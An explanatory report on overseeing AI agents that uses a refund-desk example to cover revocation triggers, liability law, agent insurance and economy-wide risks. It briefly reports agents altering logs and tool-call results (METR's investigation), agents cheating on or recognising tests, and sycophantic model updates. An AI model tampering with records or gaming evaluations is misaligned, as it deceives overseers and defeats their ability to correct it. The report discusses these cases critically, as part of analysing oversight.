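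Evidence of how well an agent decides costs least when the agent has the least authority. While a clerk still decides every refund, the shop can compare her decisions with the agent's suggestions at almost no extra cost, as long as she makes each decision before seeing the suggestion. Once the agent issues refunds without her, each comparison requires a $2 audit, so a shop that widens the agent's authority too early pays more for the same evidence.

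#### When to take authority back

Suppose the agent may pay simple refunds without a clerk's approval because its error rate is expected to be 0.1%. If that rate is correct, 500 refunds will contain half an error on average, and the chance of three or more errors is only about 1.4%. Three errors in 500 refunds are therefore a good reason to have a clerk approve payments again.

This trigger detects large changes much better than small ones. Over 500 cases, it would go off about 88% of the time if the error rate rose tenfold to 1%, but only about 8% of the time if the rate doubled.

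How often the shop applies the test also matters. If it audited 500 cases every week, an agent that kept its promise would still have about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At 50 audits a week, the shop would need ten weeks to reach 500. False alarms would be rare, but a faulty agent might go unnoticed for most of that time.

Some events should therefore be enough to restrict an agent without any statistics. The manager might suspend the agent at once if it tries to use a credential nobody gave it, alter a log or get around the float. The agencies recommend that software restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A new model version should also need approval until it passes the trial. People have to set these rules, because the agencies advise against letting an agent decide when it needs approval or change its own permissions.

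Moving an agent down to tighter limits also requires someone to take over its work. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and handling a refund costs $6, each refund takes 12 minutes, so 1,000 refunds a week take 200 hours, or five full-time clerks. Having clerks approve the agent's payments instead, at $2 each, takes about 67 hours. A shop that has kept only one clerk can do neither, so its manager will be under pressure to ignore the trigger for moving the agent down.

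### Earned trust or habit

Most people who give an agent more authority have no such thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

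Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible change, because people catch little when they approve every action. Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that the trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and people who work for the developer are unusual users.

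There are several other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they already wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day, and people who distrusted it had probably stopped long before.

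The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Not every interruption corrects an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. New users can also stop a bad action by refusing it when the agent asks for approval. If they later switch to auto-approval, they have to interrupt the agent to stop the same action, so interruptions can rise even if users are watching no more closely.

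Habit would produce much the same pattern as trust, which is also a problem for the evidence on code reviewers. Telling habit from trust would require knowing whether users give more freedom to agents that make fewer errors, and whether they take it back after a bad failure. Anthropic's study doesn't connect auto-approval to errors. Each explanation is probably true of some users, but we can't tell from the study how many.

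Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask instead whether someone can monitor the agent and step in effectively. Anthropic benefits from fewer approval requirements, but human reviewers catch only a small share of problems, which supports its argument.

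Stepping in is much easier in software, where people can test code and undo changes before release. A refund clerk who interrupts the agent after it has paid a customer is too late to stop that payment, so the method suits programmers better than it suits the manager of a refund desk. Her clerks' growing comfort with the agent is also no reason for her to give it more authority, since they would probably grow comfortable with a 2% error rate as easily as with a 0.1% one.

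## Deciding who pays: liability and insurance

Contracts, the law and insurance determine who bears the loss when an error gets past both the reviewers and the limits on the agent. A deployer that expects to pay has more reason to check the agent's work.

### One loss and five parties

Suppose the refund agent has no float and makes 1,250 wrong payments of $80 in its weekend loop. This leaves the shop about $77,000 worse off, including the cost of the two-week pause. The shop bought the agent from a vendor, which had built it on a developer's model. The vendor's code caused the loop by repeating a request whenever the payment system timed out. The agent also logged every repeat as another damaged parcel, so the courier company suspended a self-employed driver for three days, which cost him $600.

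1. The shop pays first, because the money left its account through its own login.
2. The overpaid customers owe the money back, since the shop paid them by mistake. But suing somebody for $80 costs more than $80, so the shop recovers only what people choose to return.
3. The vendor owes whatever its contract says. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the vendor uses the same cap and charges 30 cents per refund, the shop can recover at most $15,600.
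4. The developer has no contract with the shop. The vendor could claim from the developer, up to another cap, but it would have to show that the model was at fault and not its own code.
5. The driver has no contract with the shop, the vendor or the developer. American and English courts rarely compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and he may never learn why he was suspended.

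The shop therefore bears at least $61,400, or about four-fifths of its loss. It may bear more. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers often disclaim consequential damages, and such a disclaimer could rule out any claim for the two-week pause.

The vendor has a reason to want the cap. If the loop happens once in 10,000 refunds, a vendor that promised to cover the shop's losses would owe this one customer about $400,000 a year, in return for $15,600 in fees. Economists who study law generally want the loss to fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Here that could be the vendor, by fixing a few lines of code, or the shop, by setting a $5,000 float. A contract that leaves nearly all the loss with the shop gives the vendor little reason to fix the code.

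Consumers who use agents may also have to cover losses themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their bank login.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement discount, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

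Some customer service staff still make this argument. Hinton (2026), in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer’s AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, describes an airline that emailed him the wrong rebooking. A representative declined responsibility for it because "AI sends those emails".

In a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the vendor of software that screens candidates for many employers, rather than the employers that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent because they had handed part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

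California has since written the point about blaming software into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, had another cause or was partly someone else's fault. The shop can therefore still argue that the vendor was partly at fault, and the vendor can argue that the shop was partly at fault because it set no float.

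#### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim compensation from whoever made the agent. According to ActuIA, a company that develops an agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the company was not careless. A contract cannot remove the victim's right to claim. If the technology makes a defect very hard to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective.

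The directive covers injury, psychological harm and the destruction of private data, among other things, but not purely financial losses. If an agent wipes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The refund shop has no claim for its $77,000, and the driver has none for his $600. PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive either, because the data it lost belonged to a business.

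The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped more of these victims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

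The AI Act sets rules for how companies build and run AI systems. Regulators can fine companies that break them, but unlike a liability law, the Act gives victims no right to compensation. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

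These duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Even then, they will not apply to many agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent that pays refunds mainly has to comply with data protection law and transparency rules, unless it also feeds into decisions on credit or insurance.

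So European law will not require the refund shop to have anyone overseeing its agent. Where the oversight duties do apply, they don't set a minimum share of errors that must be caught, and a company could satisfy much of the text with a trained reviewer who has a stop button but catches few errors. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the duties ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which the model's developer, the agent's provider and the deployer each know only part of what went wrong.

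### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Some organisations keep human sign-off mainly so that someone is accountable for costly mistakes. Critics call that person a "liability sponge" because she takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Xu and colleagues also describe this practice, and argue that organisations should instead use human review where it reduces losses.

How much liability falls on a person who approves an agent's work depends on her legal position. An employer normally has to pay for mistakes its employees make at work, so a refund clerk who approves a bad payment might lose her job, but the shop still owes the money. A professional who signs in her own name is more exposed. An accountant who approves 300 tax returns prepared by an agent answers to her clients and her licensing body for all of them, though she may have had only two minutes to check each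 one. Hinton reports that in insurance sales a licensed person still signs when an AI agent has handled the conversation, but it is unsettled who pays if the agent gets the cover wrong.

Human review can also protect the vendor. If the contract requires the deployer to check the agent's output, the vendor can answer any claim by arguing that the deployer's own reviewer approved the output. The deployer then recovers less from the vendor because of a review it paid for.

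Making the deployer liable whether or not a person approved the action removes much of its incentive to keep a reviewer just to take the blame. The deployer then benefits from a reviewer only if she catches errors.

### When liability pays for oversight

Liability makes the deployer pay for other people's losses. In the earlier example, the shop dropped an 80% check because wrongly refused customers never complained and their losses cost it nothing. If the shop had to pay $150 for each of those refusals, the check would save $2.40 per refund and again be worth its $2 price.

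Liability can give a firm too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm to other people, and a $3,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But a shop with $60,000 in assets can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $600 and it will not buy the safeguard.

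Liability also fails if nobody can prove the cause. Hua and colleagues point out that the claimant often depends on logs held by the company that would have to pay, and the agent may have interfered with those logs. They cite METR's investigation of a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Agents researched how to tamper with their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, they altered what their tool calls returned.

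Liability also fails if the victims never learn of the harm. If only one in ten wrongly refused customers claims her $80, the shop expects to pay an average of $8 per wrongful refusal. A court could correct for this by awarding ten times the loss, but it would have to know how many victims never claimed.

Liability can even discourage oversight. If a manager plants errors and finds that her clerk catches 14% of them, a claimant's lawyer could use the record of that test, which wouldn't exist if she had never measured. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments clarify liability and make voluntary incident reporting easier, which would reduce this problem if reports could not be used against the company that filed them.

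#### Promises backed by a deposit

Hua and colleagues propose verifiable agent insurance to avoid the problems of proof and slow claims. The agent's provider makes a promise that software can check, such as "never refund the same order twice", and deposits money to back it. While the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that later changes can be detected. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. An independent verifier runs the check on the record. If the provider doesn't produce the record within three days, or the record doesn't match its fingerprints, the user wins the claim.

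On runs from three benchmarks, the method found a violation in 63.6% of those that contained one, and in 79.8% once the agents recorded permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form. The false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4% with that change. These rates are tolerable for settling disputes but not for screening every run. If 20 of 1,000 refunds contained a violation, the method without structured records would flag about 13 of them, along with about 66 refunds that contained none.

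The scheme is closer to a deposit than to insurance, since the provider's own money pays the claim and nobody pools the risk. It covers only violations of rules that software can check, which include duplicate payments but not a misjudged crack. It also pays at most once per promise in each session. If the weekend loop ran in one session, the shop would receive one payout for 1,250 duplicate refunds, so how much of its loss it recovered would depend on the size of that payout. The design also assumes that the provider has installed the recording software honestly.

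### The insurance market in late 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues think most insurance for agents still takes this form, so insurers have neither measured nor priced the risk. They cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

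Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include systems that produce text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A lawyer who handles insurance disputes has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the exclusions, according to Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August.

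The exclusion matters to the refund shop in cases that have little to do with refunds. General liability insurance covers injuries, damaged property and harms such as libel, so it would never have paid for 1,250 duplicate refunds. But suppose the agent tells a customer that a hairline crack in her kettle is harmless, and the kettle then scalds her. The old policy would probably have paid her claim, while a policy with the exclusion probably would not. Lyons expects new disputes about how far "arising out of" extends. One might arise if a designer had used AI to draw the kettle's handle.

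AI exclusions are also appearing in professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and many have lost cover without noticing. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, by the insurer Chubb, however, argues that AI multiplies existing risks and doesn't need its own category, since a chatbot that leaks personal data is still a privacy incident and bad advice from a model may still be a professional error. This argument holds only as long as existing policies don't exclude AI.

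#### Policies written for agents

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or getting stuck in a loop. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may cover the cost of investigating the incident and correcting wrong output, money lost through control failures, runaway usage charges, and third-party claims over discrimination, copyright, injury or property damage.

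One of Cowbell's examples closely resembles the refund loop. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an accounts agent that misreads approvals and pays suppliers twice. One supplier then goes bankrupt and can't repay. Cowbell assesses applicants partly on how they monitor their agents, how much authority the agents have and what controls govern them. Neither report of the launch gives a coverage limit or a price. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means state regulators have not approved its terms and no state fund pays claims if the insurer fails.

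Some other products have published limits. Cowbell Prime One, a cyber policy for companies with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue, explicitly covers AI incidents and pays up to $10 million, according to SC Media's *Cowbell Cyber launches new insurance for advanced digital risks*. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage through Lloyd's. Its policy covers third parties' financial losses from a model's errors, according to FF News, which is the coverage an accountant with an error-prone agent needs. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

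### Pricing an agent's risk

An insurer has to set a price before it has seen many claims. Trout and colleagues start from the expected loss and adjust it for how the system is built, the sector it works in and the risk that many customers fail at once. They would use test results as a substitute for claims data, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. Under their proposal, insurers would ask about safeguards and staff training, require performance tests and deliberate attacks, and repeat these during the policy. Insurers would also require a forensic report before settling a major claim.

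The report also advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, because one such failure could cause losses for many customers at once. The exclusion is understandable, but it leaves the shop uninsured against a bad model update, which it can neither prevent nor predict. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for agents (Fortune, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). The report's contributors also include people at large insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

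Xu and colleagues give an explicit formula:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ (theta) is a margin on the expected loss, and λ (lambda) is a charge for the money an insurer must hold in reserve for very bad outcomes. If a loss happens in fewer than one case in 20, the average over the worst 5% of cases is 20 times the expected loss. With λ at 0.3, one of the tested values, the second term is six times the expected loss.

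Applied to the refund desk's rare loss, with θ at 0.2, the formula gives these costs per refund:

| How the agent works | Cost without the rare loss | Expected rare loss | Premium | Total with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, no float | $3.30 | $10.00 | $72.00 | $75.30 |
| Check catches 80%, no float | $2.90 | $2.00 | $14.40 | $17.30 |
| Unchecked, $5,000 float | $3.30 | $0.50 | $3.60 | $6.90 |
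| Check catches 80%, $5,000 float | $2.90 | $0.10 | $0.72 | $3.62 |

A clerk costs $7.50, so insurance makes the agent worth using only if the shop has also set a float. The premiums are probably too high, because pricing each refund separately ignores how much an insurer saves by pooling many of them. But the ranking would stay the same with a much lower λ. A shop that has limited its loss to $5,000 may not need the insurance, since it can afford to lose that much and would save the difference.

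#### The monitored task as the unit

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should price each episode rather than set one price for a model or product, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a finance department. An episode consists of one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did. Pricing by episode works only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed kind of task, limited permissions and comparable past logs. A refund agent meets these conditions, but Xu and colleagues consider a general assistant with access to the whole company uninsurable until somebody narrows its role.

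In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, a flat price per product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on episodes missed it by $569. The flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and subsidised financial users by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would then leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

This result is weaker than it looks because nobody has a set of settled insurance claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues instead calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, which use the same logs and customer details as the price, so a small error mainly shows that the price follows those rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. The underlying danger score is also only moderately informative. On 5,000 real coding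 logs, it ranked a risky run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Why a correct price prevents nothing

If the shop pays an accurate premium and the loop happens anyway, the insurer pays the claim, but the $100,000 is still gone. Likewise, none of the pricing methods in the simulations changed the size of the worst losses. An insured shop may even check the agent's work less, which is why policies have deductibles.

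Losses fell only when Xu and colleagues used the same information to stop actions beforehand. Their rule sends an episode to review or isolates the agent if the expected saving exceeds the cost, much like the break-even rule for checking. On 1,000 real logs from coding agents, it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of episodes, compared with 18.8% under the rule. The dollar amounts, however, again came from the paper's own rules.

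Better information didn't make the simulated insurer safe either. Premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of the simulations with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8% with λ at 1, but at the higher value only about half of the simulated deployments were worth insuring. Adding the best controls raised that share to two-thirds.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to insist on precautions, and it can act sooner than a legislature whose oversight rules have been delayed until 2027 and 2028. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and to the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to make medical practice safer. Compulsory insurance could also help with the shop that has only $60,000. An insurer covering the full $1 million would expect to pay $10,000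 a year, so it would have good reason to require a $3,000 safeguard.

Electricity and surgery changed slowly enough for insurers to learn from past claims. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a claim settled two years later concerns a system no longer in use. They propose relying on tests of the current system instead of old claims. But agents that cheat or recognise a test can make the results too favourable, and insurers would be risking their own money on those results.

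Existing checklists may not help much. Kenneally says standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, although her company sells an alternative.

Insurers also care only about losses that lead to claims. A customer who is wrongly refused and gives up costs the shop and its insurer nothing, so no insurer will ask for a check on such refusals. A regulator or consumer body that audits refusals would protect her better.

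AI agents change quickly, which weakens some of an insurer's requirements much more than others. An error rate measured in January may be wrong by June, and so may a discount based on it. A spending cap, a separate backup or a log that the agent can't edit still works whichever model the vendor installs next. Insurers can require these now, before they have enough claims to know what an agent's mistakes cost.

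## What poorly checked agents could cost the whole economy

Some losses never lead to a claim or appear in anyone's accounts, such as when a security hole in an agent's code harms strangers years later. If these losses add up to more than agents earn, agents could make the economy poorer even as each firm using them gets richer. Society would then need reliable oversight to benefit from agents, even where a deployer can profit without it.

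Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, so a growing part of the economy will depend on work that nobody has checked. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model gives every task two costs:

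- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before errors show ÷ expert's experience

A firm gives a task to an agent when automating it costs less than a person's wage. The firm can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for safety on that task.

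Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate, but the second formula doesn't include computing power. The delay in that formula ranges from milliseconds, for faulty code that won't run, to years, for an investment in a start-up. The formula multiplies a wage by this delay, even though an expert can read an investment plan in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues argue that the firm is also paying the expert to answer for the result until the outcome is known.

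Experience makes a check quicker, because an expert can foresee problems that a novice has to wait for. But experts also charge more. If wages rose with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with twice the experience who finished the check in half the time would charge 2.8 times as much per hour, and the check would cost 41% more.

Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks. Agents can do 60 of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 50, but only 35 tasks are in both groups. The verifiable share is the part of the agents' work that people can afford to check, here 35 of 60, or 58%. The measurability gap is the number of tasks agents can do more cheaply than people minus the number people can afford to check, here 60 minus 50, or 10.

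The gap can understate how many tasks go unchecked. In this example agents do 25 tasks unchecked, but the gap is only 10 because people can also check 15 tasks that agents can't yet do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unchecked tasks as the real danger. If more computing power let agents do 80 tasks, and people could afford to check 40 of those, the number of unchecked tasks would rise from 25 to 40.

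The two costs divide all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do it cheaply | Safe industrial zone: a mathematical proof that software can check step by step | Runaway risk zone: a huge program whose security holes may not show for years |
| Agents can't yet do it cheaply | Human artisan zone: mending a leak in an old house, where the owner can see whether it still drips | Pure tacit zone: negotiating a peace treaty, which may take decades to prove itself |

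More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, and a shortage of experts moves them from left to right.

The model then adds up the loss:

loss = amount of agent work × share unchecked × share of unchecked work that goes against what people wanted

If agents do $1 billion of work, 42% of it goes unchecked and 5% of the unchecked work is bad, the loss is $21 million. Catalini and colleagues call this bad work a "Trojan Horse" because it looks like good work when it arrives. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps students satisfied by giving them the answers. In an economy full of such work, which they call a hollow economy, reported growth would be strong while people got less and less of what they wanted.

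The formula probably understates the harm from rare disasters. It counts $1,000 of bad code as a loss of $1,000, although a security hole in that code could cost a hundred times as much.

### Why a firm may gain from leaving work unchecked

In the model, as on the refund desk, a firm checks its agents' work only while checking saves it money, and it ignores losses that fall on others. When agents behave better, firms check less, so they take part of the benefit as lower checking costs.

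Firms also check too little because their discoveries help their competitors. Suppose 100 shops use the same refund agent, which has a hidden fault that will cost each of them $1,000. Finding the fault would cost $20,000 and save the shops $100,000 in total, but no single shop will spend $20,000 to save $1,000.

Customers may not reward careful firms either. One accountant might charge $300 for a tax return she has checked, while another charges $100 for one that an agent prepared and nobody read. Clients who can't tell the two returns apart will choose the cheaper one, and the careful accountant may have to stop checking or close.

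Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme result from a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can reliably distinguish the machines that copy themselves too readily from those that work properly, the faulty ones take over. Machines end up producing only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result is a theoretical limit, not a forecast.

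There is little direct evidence that firms already pass such losses on to others. Catalini and colleagues cite Google's 2024 and 2025 DORA reports on software teams, in which greater use of AI was associated with less stable software releases, even though teams felt more productive. This correlation is consistent with hidden costs, but it doesn't show that AI caused the instability. A team whose software crashes also bears much of the cost rather than passing it on.

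### Fewer experts to do the checking

Catalini and colleagues think expertise could shrink in two ways. First, agents could take over the routine work that juniors learn from. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the hours people practise and decays at a steady rate.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 units of experience, loses 10% a year to retirement and forgetting, and gains 100 units a year from juniors' work, so the stock stays level. If agents take over 60% of that work, the yearly gain falls to 40 units and the stock slowly shrinks towards 400, with 764 units left after five years and 621 after ten. At unchanged wages, a check would cost 31% more after five years and eventually two and a half times as much. Employers would save on juniors' wages at once but would not notice the shortage of experts until much later.

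The best evidence for this comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whom Catalini and colleagues cite. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted it. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a software hiring boom, may have contributed. Fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experts in ten years, but it is too early to have observed that.

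Beane (2019), which they also cite, found that trainee surgeons had to learn essential skills unofficially after robots changed how operations were done. This is closer to the mechanism in the model, but it covers only one profession. In the census survey, most American firms that used AI said it only helped with tasks that workers still did, so workers probably still get much of the practice.

Second, experts train their own replacements. Each time a refund clerk overrules the agent on a hairline crack, the shop gets another labelled example. After 5,000 of them, the shop may no longer need her. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to share what she knows gains little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge.

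Hadfield and Koh describe a similar feedback loop within firms. Agents produce data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm can copy the improvement to every agent it runs. This could favour large firms, which collect the most data.

As an example of the curse, Catalini and colleagues cite Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that finds security holes experienced auditors had missed for years. But they attribute its success to searching entire programs exhaustively, so the example doesn't show that auditors' corrections taught the tool to replace them.

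The curse may also harm experts more than society. A second model trained on the clerk's 5,000 decisions could check photos more cheaply. Catalini and colleagues make a similar point when they advise firms to collect records of failures and near misses. The danger is that a case the records don't cover, such as a new kind of fraud, will come up when the shop no longer has anyone who can recognise it.

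### One fault in thousands of firms

The losses so far build up case by case. A shared fault can cause them all at once.

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The expected total is $100 million a year. How much it varies depends on whether the failures have a common cause:

| Cause of the failures | Expected loss per year | Standard deviation | What a bad year looks like |
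|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | $100 million | $10 million | Rarely above $130 million |
| A shared fault behind a tenth of each firm's risk | $100 million | $320 million | About $10 billion, once in 1,000 years |
| One shared fault | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion, once in 100 years |

An insurer with $150 million could comfortably cover the separate faults but would fail if the shared one struck. The middle row matters most in practice. Even if 90% of the risk is separate, the shared 10% makes the total loss about 30 times as variable as it would be if all the risk were separate. A firm looking only at its own 1% risk could not tell which row it was in.

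Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve over 80% of deployments. If each served 2,700 of the 10,000 firms, a fault at one provider could cost $2.7 billion. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on.

Trout and colleagues mention two things that reduce this risk. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps much less when a model keeps working but gets things wrong than when it goes offline, because everybody notices an outage.

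In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic. If a similar update made refund agents more generous, every shop using the model could start overpaying on the same day. The shops would see no outage, and each might blame its own customers for the extra refunds.

Shared errors can also distort prices. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge how much their owners would like a certain kettle. Random errors would cancel out, but if all the agents run on a model that favours one brand, demand for that brand rises and its price stops reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent make errors that "do not wash out in the aggregate".

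Economy-wide failures caused by poorly checked agents will probably also be hard to predict. Economists usually study financial contagion by specifying how each participant behaves and then working out how a shock spreads, but nobody can yet specify how an AI agent will behave in unusual conditions. The closest precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market in 15 minutes. Share prices recovered most of the loss the same day, but a wrong payment or a deleted database stays that way unless someone fixes it.

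#### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues suppose, in their worst case, that an AI disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage and that the United States then loses several trillion dollars of output over five years. A $3 trillion loss would be about 2% of the country's output in that time.

Trout and colleagues argue that most of the loss would come from people's reactions. Insurers would withdraw cover, firms would stop adopting AI, regulators would clamp down and investors would pull out. They base this on models of cyber catastrophes and on the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism cover vanished and large building projects stopped.

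Their own figures for 2001 support a total much smaller than $3 trillion. In 2026 dollars, the deaths and destroyed property cost $56 billion, and all losses came to about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. The same ratio would turn $100 billion of damage into $270 billion, while reaching $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

Trout and colleagues give reasons to expect a higher ratio. The American economy has come to depend heavily on AI investment, and losses after 2001 could have been worse if the government had not stepped in. A ratio of 30 is therefore possible, but it would take something like a crash in AI investment. Such a crash could also happen without a disaster, if returns disappointed investors, and better oversight of agents wouldn't prevent that.

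### How well the argument holds up

Catalini and colleagues don't fit their model to data, so we can't use it to estimate how large the unchecked part of the economy is or how fast it is growing. Their prediction of a widening gap follows largely from their assumption that more computing power makes work cheaper to do but not to check.

Agents can't do more than 100% of tasks, so any steady fall in the cost of checking would eventually close the gap. If that cost fell by 20% a year, a check that now costs ten times what a firm would pay would become affordable in about ten years. The question would then be how much damage unchecked agents could do in the meantime.

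Some work is already very easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein structures, which people can verify without understanding how the AI found them. A proof checker can go through thousands of steps mechanically, although somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Some ordinary business checks are similar, such as looking for an earlier refund on the same order, but nobody has measured how much of the economy's work is this easy to check.

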